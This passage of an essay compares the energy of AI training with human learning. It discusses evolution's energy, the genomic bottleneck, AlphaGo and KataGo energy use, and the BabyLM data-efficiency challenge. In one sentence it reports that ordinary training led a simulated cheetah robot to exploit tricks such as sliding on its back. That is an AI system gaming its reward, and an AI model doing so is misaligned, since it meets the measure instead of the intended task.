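| What the count includes | Energy | Grok 4 runs |
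|---|---|---|
| Brains of 100 billion people, to age 20 | 3.5 × 10⁸ GWh | 1.1 million |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons (10⁴¹ FLOP) | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ GWh | 1.8 trillion |
| All life for 4 billion years | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ to 3.5 × 10¹⁹ GWh | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |

Lloyd and Reilly also count life's operations, and get 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵². They define an operation as a change in a chemical bond that serves some biological function, which is very different from a FLOP. By their count, even the human brain performs at most a few percent of the body's operations, because most of the chemistry keeps cells alive.

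The choice of divisor matters even more here than it did for the 100 billion. The energy used by all nervous systems comes to 5,600 GWh, or 18 Grok 4 training runs, for each person who has ever lived, and 225 runs for each person alive today. On this accounting, producing one human took far more energy than producing Grok 4.

But the same billion years of evolution also produced every other animal, so the total could just as reasonably be divided among all of them. Divided among 10²¹ animals, it is about half a kilowatt-hour each, which a human brain uses in little more than a day. Facts about evolution don't determine whether to divide by one, by 8 billion or by 10²¹.

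### How much of that energy intelligence needed

Most of evolution's energy went on things other than intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and that much of its power goes into contests such as the one between immune systems and parasites. Very dangerous environments also select against intelligence, because an animal likely to die soon has little time to benefit from learning. An engineer evolving intelligent software could avoid much of this. They say nobody knows how large the saving would be, and that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

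Cotra similarly argues that the number of animals alive at any time depends on how many an environment can feed, so it was probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Whether an animal reproduced was also a noisy signal of how good its brain was. She therefore treats the anchor as close to an upper limit. She thought it about 90% likely that this much computation or less would be enough to produce transformative AI with the methods of 2020.

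Other critics think the anchor is too low. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) objects that it includes the animals' brains but omits their environment, which anyone repeating evolution on a computer would also have to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the computation this would take but gave up, because nobody knows how simple an environment could be and still produce intelligence. They cite one estimate of 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such realism would help, and expect an environment designed to reward reasoning to work better than a copy of nature.

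This objection affects the number of operations but not the amount of energy, because evolution took place among real rocks and weather and so used no energy to simulate them.

Shulman and Bostrom warn that human intelligence may have evolved by luck. Even if intelligence were so hard to evolve that it appeared on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would see that evolution had succeeded there, just as they would if it succeeded everywhere. We therefore can't infer from our own existence, at least in any simple way, whether a billion years of animal evolution is usually enough to produce intelligence. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only successful cases contain anyone to observe them.

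The energy used on Earth is the same either way, but the energy one should expect to need would have to include all the planets where evolution failed. Ahuja and Schmidt cite Ege Erdil's estimate that this could raise the anchor by up to a factor of a million. Shulman and Bostrom are less worried, because they conclude that other evidence, such as the timing of major steps and the traits that evolved more than once in separate lineages, rules out many of the ways intelligence could be very hard to evolve. How far this removes the problem depends on unsettled questions about how observers should reason from their own existence.

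### What fits in the genome

However much energy evolution used, a newborn receives the result mainly as DNA. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter has four possible values and so holds two bits, which gives a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador rounds this up to a limit of 1 gigabyte and compares it to about an hour of streaming video. The 32 billion parameters of the larger Olmo 3 model take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, about 85 times the genome's 750 megabytes.

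If all the energy used by nervous systems since the first neurons went into adding those 6 billion bits to the genome, each bit took about as much energy as 300 Grok 4 training runs. Evolution also produced other results with that energy, including every other species, but the figure illustrates how slowly natural selection adds information to a genome.

Zador shows that the genome is much too small to list the brain's connections. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so identifying the target of a connection takes 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is a little over 10¹¹. Listing 10¹⁴ connections would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome holds. This estimate ignores the strength of each connection and assumes that the whole genome is used to specify the brain's wiring, although it also has to describe the rest of the body.

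Some animals have genomes large enough to specify all their neural wiring. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so a complete table of their possible connections would take about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million. The wiring is largely identical in worms of the same inbred strain.

In larger brains, the genome must instead contain rules for growing connections. A short rule, such as one that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbours, can apply to any number of neurons. The brain also seems to reuse the same small circuits many times. A brain's design must pass through so little DNA that Zador calls this constraint the "genomic bottleneck".

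He suspects that the bottleneck is useful because only fairly general rules fit through it, and general rules are more likely to work in new situations. Genomes can grow much larger than ours, as the marbled lungfish's did, at more than 40 times the size. So the small size of the human genome may be an advantage that evolution kept.

Some abilities pass through the bottleneck. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs its own species' burrow. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer to look at faces when first shown them. Zador takes examples like these to show that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning.

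He acknowledges that humans are an outlier because we spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. He stresses that in humans the genome and experience work together. For example, the genome supplies a brain area that specializes in faces, and we learn particular faces through experience. He suggests that language works similarly, with inherited circuits that let a child quickly learn the words and grammar of any language.

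### Compressing a network through a small generator

Zador and his colleagues later tested whether a tiny "genome" can hold a working skill (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). They used two artificial networks. A large one does the task, such as recognizing handwritten digits. A much smaller one, the generator, acts as the genome and produces the large network's weights, which set the strength of its connections. Each neuron in the large network has a label of ten binary digits. The generator takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces the entire large network.

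The researchers trained the two in alternation:

1. They trained the large network on the task for a short time.
2. They trained the generator to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it could.
3. They replaced the large network's weights with the generator's imperfect copy, and began again.

After 500 rounds for the digits, the researchers measured how well a newly generated network did before any training of its own, the equivalent of an animal's ability at birth.

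| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. A generator with 1,973 parameters was thus enough to encode most of the skill of a network with over 600,000. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to 10%, so the generator had captured the pattern of connections and not just their typical sizes.

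The method also worked for video games. In BeamRider, a shooting game, a network generated with about 3,500-fold compression played almost as well in its first games as a fully trained one. In a simulation where a cheetah-like robot must run forward, ordinary training often led the robot to use tricks such as sliding on its back. The generated networks ran normally from the start. When the researchers increased gravity by half, these networks adapted faster than uncompressed ones, which first had to unlearn their tricks.

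To the researchers' surprise, the networks that started with an inherited ability to recognize photographs didn't learn any faster than other networks. They performed better at the start and then improved along the same curve. The compressed genome had replaced some training but hadn't made the rest more efficient.

Networks that began with weights for recognizing digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than networks that began with random weights. Transfer from photographs to house numbers worked better. Inheriting all nine layers cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one, whether the weights came from a generator or an uncompressed copy. When networks inherited only the early layers, which pick out simple visual features, the generator did better than the copy. A network that inherited just the first layer reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes with the generator,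 compared with 4.8 with the copy.

These experiments didn't save energy on the first network. The 500 rounds for the digits used 10,000 images each, or 5 million in all. An ordinary network needs about 20 passes through 60,000 images, or 1.2 million, to reach 98%. Finding the genome took about four times as much training as teaching one network, even before counting the training of the generator. The method would save energy only if many networks inherited the result, as many animals inherit a genome.

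Compressing a network into a genome was also much easier in the experiments than it is in nature. The compression was 322-fold, far less than the 600,000-fold that a human brain requires. The generator could also copy what the large network had learned in its "lifetime", whereas children don't genetically inherit what their parents learned. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their method biologically unrealistic, though they think its overall effect resembles natural selection.

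*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later variation on this design, in which the genome stores a range of likely values for each connection instead of a single fixed value. Two networks built from the same genome therefore differ slightly, as twins' brains do.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to memory. Its network receives a stream of ones and zeros and must track features of the most recent digits, such as whether their sum is odd or even. The network grows by adding copies of the same small module, and each copy lets it handle one more digit. A generator produces the connections between modules.

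Training those connections directly means adjusting a separate set for every module. With 80 neurons per module and a memory of 40 digits, that is about 240,000 weights. The generator's size stays nearly constant as the memory grows, so it needs far fewer parameters. Among networks with small modules, those whose connections came from a generator were also less affected by random changes to those connections. But Hamidi and colleagues measured efficiency by the number of parameters they had to train, and a network with few trainable parameters can still take a lot of computation to train.

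### What evolution corresponds to in machine learning

People disagree about how much of evolution's energy to count because they disagree about which part of building an AI model evolution resembles. Those who want to count all of it see evolution as the brain's training. A language model starts from random parameters, so it has to learn in one training run what an animal partly inherits and partly learns from experience. Zador makes this point when he suggests that "supervised learning", the usual name for training on labelled examples, could just as well be called "supervised evolution".

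If evolution is the right thing to compare with a training run, training a frontier model takes far less computation. Cotra's evolution anchor, which estimates the operations evolution used, is 14 orders of magnitude larger than the total for training Grok 4. Even if that estimate were a million times too high, evolution would still have used 200 million times as many operations.

This view is weak because evolution can't have taught people most of what they know. Nobody is born knowing Mandarin or calculus, and the genome is too small to store them. A 20-year-old's brain contains far more information than the genome does, and the difference must come largely from experience. If evolution is treated as the equivalent of AI training, those 20 years of learning have no equivalent in the comparison.

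Others therefore compare evolution to the design of the learning algorithm. On this view, the genome is like the program that defines a model and its training procedure, and the training happens during a person's life. The sizes fit better because the program, like the genome, is tiny compared with what it produces. The move from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would then resemble the appearance of a new species, and developers' experiments would resemble natural selection. This reasoning underlies both the comparison of the reference human's 3.5 MWh with a final training run and the lifetime anchor, which estimates the computation a brain performs while a person grows up.

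The match between genomes and programs isn't exact either. A deer mouse's genome encodes how to dig a burrow, while a developer's training program contains almost no knowledge of the world. Cotra considered whether researchers could build a transformative model with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and was sceptical. Relative to the computation it performs, such a model would have over a million times fewer parameters than an ordinary network. Nobody knew how to design one, or whether existing training methods could find good values for its parameters.

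Treating evolution as a prior avoids both difficulties. A prior is what a learner assumes before it sees any data. Cotra suggests that babies may be born with a rough sense of what faces look like, how languages are built, where one object ends and another begins, and how things fall. A learner with correct assumptions needs fewer examples to reach the same ability, so it uses less energy.

A more useful way to credit evolution in the comparison is to estimate how much learning the genome saves, rather than how much energy it took to produce. If inherited priors replace nine-tenths of the learning a child would otherwise need, for instance, a child without them would use 35 MWh instead of the reference human's 3.5 MWh, and the ratio of Grok 4's training energy to the human figure would fall from 89,000 to 8,900. The priors would have to replace about 89,000 childhoods of learning to close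 the gap entirely.

No one has measured how much learning the human genome replaces. In Shuvaev and colleagues' photograph experiment, the genome's benefit was exactly the training it let a network skip. A human genome might provide a greater benefit, if Zador is right that inherited structure also speeds up later learning. The benefit must also vary by skill. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve the brain's starting point for vision and movement, but almost no time to do so for algebra or programming, which are much closer to what people use language models for.

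### What models inherit

AI models also get some of evolution's results, because people with evolved brains wrote nearly all of the text that models first learned from. Lloyd and Reilly write that artificial intelligence is founded on human language, while natural intelligence is founded on the laws of nature. When people describe a cup falling off a table, they have already divided the scene into objects and picked out the event that matters, so a model that learns to predict their sentences doesn't have to work out those divisions from raw images.

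Engineers also pass on some of what evolution found when they base AI models on animal brains and learning. Zador points out that the visual cortex partly inspired convolutional networks, which process images, and that the reinforcement learning behind DeepMind's game-playing programs drew on studies of how animals learn. Engineers who start from a design that evolution found avoid some of the search that produced it.

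Tom's Hardware's objection to Altman therefore holds, and evolution's energy belongs in both totals or in neither. Including it in both makes the totals useless for comparing learners. With 350 million GWh added to each total, Grok 4 took 1.0000009 times as much energy as a person. It also took almost exactly as much as BERT, although training Grok 4 used 310,000 times as much electricity.

Leaving evolution out of both totals favours the child by the energy it would take to learn what the genome provides. A child is born with the genome's rules already built into the brain, so the 3.5 MWh excludes the energy to learn them. A language model has to extract what it inherits from text during training, and its 310 GWh includes the energy for that work.

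## AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

Board games avoid two of the problems in comparing a person with a language model, because both players do the same task and their results put them on a single scale of skill. In the best-known match of this kind, held in Seoul in March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

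The figure of about 1 MW that accounts of the match often give for AlphaGo's power draw is much too high. They compare it with the 20 W drawn by Lee's brain, a ratio of 50,000. It is fair to compare the power each used while playing, but this leaves out the energy each used to learn the game.

### Where the 1 MW came from

The figure appears as early as the week after the match, in Mattheij's *Another Way Of Looking At Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, which compares the contest to a race between a runner and a Formula 1 car. Mattheij wrote that AlphaGo ran on 1,920 CPUs (ordinary processors) and 280 GPUs, at 200 W each. But 2,200 chips at 200 W draw 440 kW, less than half the figure he gives. Cooling and other equipment might explain some of the difference, though he doesn't mention either.

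Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* gives a smaller machine, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Those figures come from a paper that DeepMind's researchers published in Nature that January, two months before the match, and describe an earlier version of the program, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui. At 200 W each, the chips would draw 276 kW, close to the 300 kW that Kaushik Roy of Purdue University gave for AlphaGo, as Malik (2018) reports in *ai needs power lots of it*.

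*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), a later DeepMind post, includes a chart of the power each version of AlphaGo needed. The version that beat Lee ran on 48 TPUs, Google's AI chips, rated at about 10 kW in total, which is about 500 times the power of a brain rather than 50,000 times.

The chart may leave out the CPUs' power. It puts the Fan Hui version at just over 40 kW, which is about 230 W for each of the 176 GPUs and leaves nothing for the 1,202 CPUs. If the version that played Lee used as many CPUs, at 200 W each, it would have drawn about 250 kW, or 12,500 times as much as a brain. Even then, the 1 MW figure would be four times too high.

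Lee's brain used 70 watt-hours during the first game, which lasted about three and a half hours. AlphaGo would have used 35 kWh if it drew 10 kW, or 3.5 MWh if it drew 1 MW. The higher figure is as much as the reference human's brain uses in 20 years.

### Learning Go by self-play

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee first learned from thousands of games between human players. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself. Because it used no human games, its learning energy can be compared with a human's more cleanly than that of a language model, which learns from text that people wrote.

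Programs of this type combine a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search then explores how the game might continue, but it can't try every possibility. Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo as a personal project, says in *Eric Jang*, an interview with Dwarkesh, that a game can offer about 361 choices at each of 300 turns, or 361³⁰⁰ sequences before allowing for repeats.

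The search therefore scores the moves available at each position and follows the one with the highest score. The open-source program KataGo uses this rule, from Wu (2019), *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*:

**score = average result so far + 1.1 × network's probability × √(visits to all moves) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)**

The first part favours moves that have led to good results so far. The second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often. After several hundred explorations, the search has usually found a better move than the network's initial choice. Training adjusts the network to predict the move the search chose and the eventual winner. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better examples for the next round of training.

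After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero for 40 days in total. According to the outside estimate *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, the experiment drew as much power as 12,760 human brains, or 255 kW at 20 W per brain. That comes to 18 MWh over three days, as much as five reference humans use, and 245 MWh over 40 days, as much as 70 use.

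Tom's Hardware's *AlphaGo Zero Learns To Play Go From Scratch With No Human Data* mistakenly says the newest versions needed only four TPUs for training. Four TPUs were enough to play a game, but training took far more.

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by the same method. Wu reports that its main Go run used 5,000 TPUs for a total of 41 TPU-years, or three days on all of them. The run used about 83 MWh, or 24 reference humans, assuming the roughly 210 W per TPU implied by DeepMind's chart plus 10% for cooling and electrical losses. This may be too low, because DeepMind reported 13 days of Go training when it published the work in Science in 2018. That would bring the total to about 360 MWh, or 100 reference humans.

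ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, used 2,000 Nvidia V100s for about two weeks. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the same type of chip. At GPT-3's power per chip and PUE, ELF OpenGo would have used 235 MWh.

KataGo took far less energy to train. David Wu trained it to surpass ELF in 19 days with about 27 V100s. On the same assumptions, that used 4.5 MWh, or 1.3 times the reference human's total. Lee was 33 when he played AlphaGo, and a brain running at 20 W for 33 years uses 5.8 MWh. So a program could learn Go to a superhuman level with less energy than Lee's brain had used by the time of the match.

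| Training run | Chip time | Energy | Reference humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Not published | 245 MWh | 70 |
| AlphaZero, Go only | 41 TPU-years | 83 MWh | 24 |
| ELF OpenGo | 74 GPU-years | 235 MWh | 67 |
| KataGo, first main run | 1.4 GPU-years | 4.5 MWh | 1.3 |
| KataGo, by 2022 | 41 GPU-years | 130 MWh | 37 |

The last row comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which reports that KataGo's later networks were trained for over 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days. KataGo's developers used much of the compute they had saved to make the program even stronger.

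These programs need far more practice than people do. AlphaGo Zero played roughly 30 million games against itself in 40 days of training, and KataGo's first run took 4.2 million. A professional who played three games a day for 40 years would finish about 44,000. KataGo played about 96 times that many, and AlphaGo Zero nearly 700 times.

But each practice game used very little energy. KataGo's 4.5 MWh works out to about 1.1 watt-hours per game, including the training of the network, which a brain uses in three minutes. Lee's brain used 66 times as much in a single game against AlphaGo. KataGo learned much less from each game than a person would, and made up for it by playing games very cheaply. (Some were on smaller boards, which makes them cheaper still.)

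### How KataGo saved computation

Wu estimates, both from GPU-years and from a rough count of the networks' work during self-play, that KataGo trained with about 50 times less computation than ELF. Jang puts the reduction at 40-fold. The two programs were close in strength, with KataGo winning 60 to 64% of the games in three 400-game matches. They also trained on the same model of chip, so nearly all of the energy saving came from doing fewer operations rather than using less energy for each.

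One problem with AlphaZero's method is that its two kinds of learning need different amounts of search. The network needs examples from deep searches to learn which moves are good. It also needs many finished games to learn who is winning, because each game produces only one result. AlphaZero searched equally deeply on every turn, which was a compromise between the two.

On a random quarter of turns, KataGo ran a full search of 600 positions, later 1,000, and recorded the result for training. On the other turns it searched only 100 positions, later 200, to finish the game quickly. This let it play many more games with the same computation without losing many of the deep searches.

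Wu also gave KataGo more detailed feedback by training it to predict the final score and which player would own each point on the board. The result of a game doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged. With the ownership predictions, a mistake in one corner led to a correction about that corner.

Wu measured each technique's contribution by repeating the first two days of training without it and seeing how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

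| Technique | Reduction in training time |
|---|---|
| Varying the depth of search | 1.37-fold |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then dropping the bad ones from the training examples | 1.25-fold |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60-fold |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30-fold |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65-fold |
| Extra inputs and shortcuts specific to Go | 1.55-fold |

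These multiply to about ninefold. Wu suspects this is too low, because several of the techniques were still becoming more useful when the two-day tests ended. He attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering. KataGo also started with a small network and enlarged it in steps. The first network took about a twenty-fourth as much computation per position as the last, by Wu's rule of thumb.

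The first four techniques aren't specific to Go, and together they account for a factor of 3.6. Wu thinks they could transfer to other kinds of learning, but they may not transfer even to other board games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which treats KataGo as its closest precedent, cautions that what helps in Go may not be the best use of computation in chess, where games are shorter.

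By 2026, according to Jang, a few thousand dollars of rented computing was enough to build a strong Go program, a job that had once taken DeepMind a research team and millions of dollars.

### Playing on less power

AlphaGo Zero also needed less power to play, running on four TPUs compared with 48 for the version that beat Lee. If each TPU drew 210 W, the four together drew 840 W, about as much as 40 human brains.

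Chess computers had already come to need far less power. Roy puts the power use of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 15 kW. Mattheij notes that by 2009 a program called Pocket Fritz, running on a mobile phone that used a few watts, played as well as Deep Blue while examining only a small fraction as many positions. He asked how long it would be before a computer could beat the best human Go player using no more power than the human.

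In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games in Seoul against the Go program KataGo. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, so the organizers gave Shin a two-stone handicap and much more time. The handicap was worth about 17 points at the start, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns.

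Shin lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points and the deciding game by 11.5, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*.

KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to a machine-written news brief, DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*. MSI's specification, *GeForce RTX 3090 VENTUS 3X 24G OC* (2024), rates one card at 350 W, so four draw up to 1.4 kW, the power used by 70 human brains.

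The gap in energy was smaller than the gap in power because KataGo was idle for most of each game. The second game took 4 hours 50 minutes and 299 moves. KataGo made about 150 of those moves, so it computed for at most 50 minutes, and its cards used about 1.2 kWh. Shin's brain used about 0.097 kWh over the whole game. KataGo therefore used about 12 times as much energy as Shin, not counting the rest of the computer or the power the cards drew while idle. KataGo was strong enough that Shin needed a head start.

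The same cards could have computed for about 1.7 seconds per move on Shin's 97 watt-hours. Nobody seems to have tested whether KataGo could beat him in an even game at that speed. Such a test would come close to answering Mattheij's question, but the machine already no longer needs thousands of times as much energy as a human to win at Go.

### One champion from many players

The comparisons of learning so far compare one training run with one person. This arguably makes people look more efficient than they are, because nobody knows how to raise a Go champion on purpose. A training run of AlphaZero, or of its successor MuZero (which learned the same games without being given the rules to use in its search), could be expected to produce a player of champion strength, whereas many people have to learn the game to produce one human champion.

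The number depends on who is counted. Tens of thousands of children have trained seriously to become professionals. Roughly 100 million people know how to play Go, and about 1.4 billion live in China, Japan and South Korea, where nearly all the top players come from.

If 10,000 serious students each count as one reference human, finding a champion took 35 GWh. That is 150 times the energy used to train ELF and nearly 8,000 times the energy used in KataGo's first run. For 100 million players the total is 350,000 GWh, more than 1,000 times the energy used to train Grok 4, and for 1.4 billion people it is 4.9 million GWh. Champions also decline, often after five or ten years at the top, and the search has to start again, whereas a trained program doesn't get weaker.

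It makes more sense to count only the energy these people's brains used while they were studying Go. They also learned many other things, whereas KataGo only plays Go, and nearly all of the 100 million would have grown up and used the same energy if the game had never existed. Training for eight hours a day for five years would use about 290 kWh per student. For 10,000 students, the total is 2.9 GWh, or about 830 reference humans. This is a twelfth of the earlier total, but still 12 times what ELF used and 650 times what KataGo used.

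The same correction makes a single student look much more efficient. KataGo's 4.5 MWh is 15 times the 290 kWh that one student's brain uses in those five years. Most serious students never become champions, but many get very good. So a person learns to play Go well with less energy than KataGo's first run took, and the machine uses less only when the goal is to produce the very best player.

Producing a champion may not be the right goal, since "champion" is a relative title. If only 1,000 people played Go, one of them would still be the best. A large population of players raises the standard at the top, but nobody has measured by how much, and much of the 350,000 GWh may have added very little.

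An absolute standard of skill removes this problem but creates another, because no number of people has been enough to reach the level of the best programs. Go programs and players have Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players predicts their results:

**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating gap ÷ 400))**

DeepMind's chart gives the version that beat Lee a rating of about 3,700 and AlphaGo Zero a rating of over 5,000. With a gap of 1,300 points, the weaker player should win about one game in 1,800. But a program with a very high rating can still have weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* showed that a program trained specifically to exploit the Go program KataGo could beat it.

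Developing the Go programs also involved a search. DeepMind built several versions of AlphaGo before AlphaZero, and Wu drew on all of that work and ran his own tests. If the human energy total includes the students who fall short, the machine total should include those experiments. Supporters of the selection argument answer that the research only has to be done once, while people have to search for a new champion in every generation. This is a good answer for Go, where the methods are published and anyone can reuse them, but a weaker one for language models, whose developers keep experimenting.

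For Grok 4, the effect of the selection argument depends on how rare the skill is. Training Grok 4 used as much energy as 89,000 reference humans, so the energy use is equal for a skill that one person in 89,000 reaches, provided that Grok 4 has it too. Nearly every adult can read a letter or add up a bill, so for those skills there is no selection to count and the ratio remains 89,000 to one.

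## The BabyLM Challenge: learning from as few words as a child hears

KataGo played about a hundred times as many games as a professional plays in a career, but used very little energy on each. Similarly, a recent language model trains on more than 100,000 times as many words as a child hears, but it can process each word with less energy than the child's brain uses per word heard.

### How many words a child hears

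Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, counting overheard speech, and fewer than 100 million by age 13, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) cites three studies whose estimates for age five range from 6 to 60 million. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) gives an upper bound of 30 to 40 million by age three, or about a million a month. At that rate, a child would pass 100 million before turning nine.

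The reference human also keeps learning for seven years after age 13, and reads. Someone who hears 7 million words a year until age 20, and reads for an hour a day at 250 words a minute from age 10, takes in about 195 million words. That is about twice the usual figure, but the difference is small compared with the gap.

At about 1.3 tokens per word, 100 million words is 130 million tokens.

| Model | Training text | Multiple of a child's 100 million words |
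|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | Over 3 billion words | Over 30 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion tokens | 2,300 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 2 trillion tokens | 15,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 15 trillion tokens | 115,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 6 trillion tokens | 46,000 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion tokens | 280,000 |

### What a child's words would cost a large model

Suppose a model with a trillion parameters went through a child's 100 million words once. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, this would take:

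**6 × 10¹² parameters × 1.3 × 10⁸ tokens = 7.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP**

At Grok 4's estimated 450 billion operations per joule, that is 0.48 MWh, which the reference human's brain uses in less than three years. At the more cautious 270 billion, it is 0.8 MWh, or four and a half years of the brain's energy use. Many models of this size use only a small part of their parameters on each token. If the model used a thirtieth, the pass would take about 16 kWh.

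The full trillion-parameter model uses about 17 joules per word. A brain running at 20 W for 13 years uses 82 joules for each of the 100 million words it hears, although it does much else in that time. The model's large energy use therefore comes from the amount of text it trains on. Training it on 30 trillion tokens instead of 100 million words would raise the energy used from half a megawatt-hour to 110,000 megawatt-hours.

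However, a model with thousands of parameters for every token it sees learns hardly anything general from the single pass that half a megawatt-hour allows. The reference human's 3.5 MWh would be enough for about seven passes, but nobody knows how to produce a model with a 20-year-old's knowledge from seven passes over a child's words.

### The rules and tests

In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on about as many words as a child hears. One track allows 100 million words, and another allows 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. The organizers supply text, more than half of it speech, including talk addressed to children and film subtitles. Since 2024, entrants have been able to use their own text within the word limit.

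The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Other tests, taken from the benchmarks GLUE and SuperGLUE, cover understanding, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Models get some extra training on each of these tasks before being tested on it. Later rounds added EWoK, which tests elementary knowledge of the world. They also added measures of whether models have difficulty with the same words as people do when reading, and whether they learn words in the same order.

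In the first two years, entrants could repeat the text as often as they liked. The 2023 winner was ELC-BERT, a variant of BERT in which each layer can draw on all the earlier layers. It made over 450 passes through the 100-million-word collection and over 2,000 through the 10-million-word one. Warstadt and colleagues note that it processed about as many examples as the original BERT, from a collection about 3% as large.

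Its successor, GPT-BERT, won both text tracks in 2024. It learns both to predict the next word and to fill in a blanked-out word from the text on both sides. The second task is shifted by one position so that a single network can do both, and a mix of about one part prediction to seven parts filling in worked well.

| Learner | Text | Grammar (BLiMP) | Understanding (GLUE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT (2023) | 10 million words | 80% | 74% |
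| ELC-BERT (2023) | 100 million words | 85% | 78% |
| GPT-BERT (2024) | 10 million words | 81% | 77% |
| GPT-BERT (2024) | 100 million words | 86% | 82% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 84% |
| People | Under 100 million words by 13 | 89% | – |

On grammar, models trained on as many words as a child hears beat one trained on 15,000 times as many. The comparison on understanding favors the small models, because they had extra training on each task, while Llama 2 had only a few examples in its prompt. When the organizers tested small models on these tasks before the competition, without the extra training, the models did no better than chance.

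The models did much worse on tests of world knowledge. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports that most entries scored near the 50% expected from guessing, and that the best, GPT-BERT, reached 58%. It also reports that entries that used more computation scored higher, so a competition meant to reward learning from little text partly rewarded repeating that text more times.

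### Ten passes at most

In 2025 the organizers capped the total number of words a model could process, counting repeats, at ten times each track's word limit. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, explain that children don't hear everything they are told hundreds of times, and that unlimited repetition favours well-funded groups. The earlier rules relied on the idea that people go back over their memories, which Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, criticize as unsupported. They also point out that even ten passes is more than a child gets.

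*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the link between computation and score mostly disappeared in the text tracks under the cap. But progress also stalled. The organizers retrained GPT-BERT under the new rules as a baseline, and with 100 million words its best version averaged 63.0 across the language tests. The winning entry, a diffusion model that learns to restore text with varying amounts blanked out, averaged 58.4. With 10 million words, the winner beat the baseline by 58.3 to 57.3. That winner's training blanked out hard-to-predict words more often than easy ones.

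The 2026 round kept the cap. On 8 September the leading entry in the 10-million-word track came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system at Zhejiang University that runs research projects by itself. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system searched the literature, designed methods and ran the experiments. Its model averaged 42.25 over nine measures, against 41.80 for the best entry from anyone else. Two of the nine measure resemblance to human reading and word learning, so the average isn't a percentage of correct answers.

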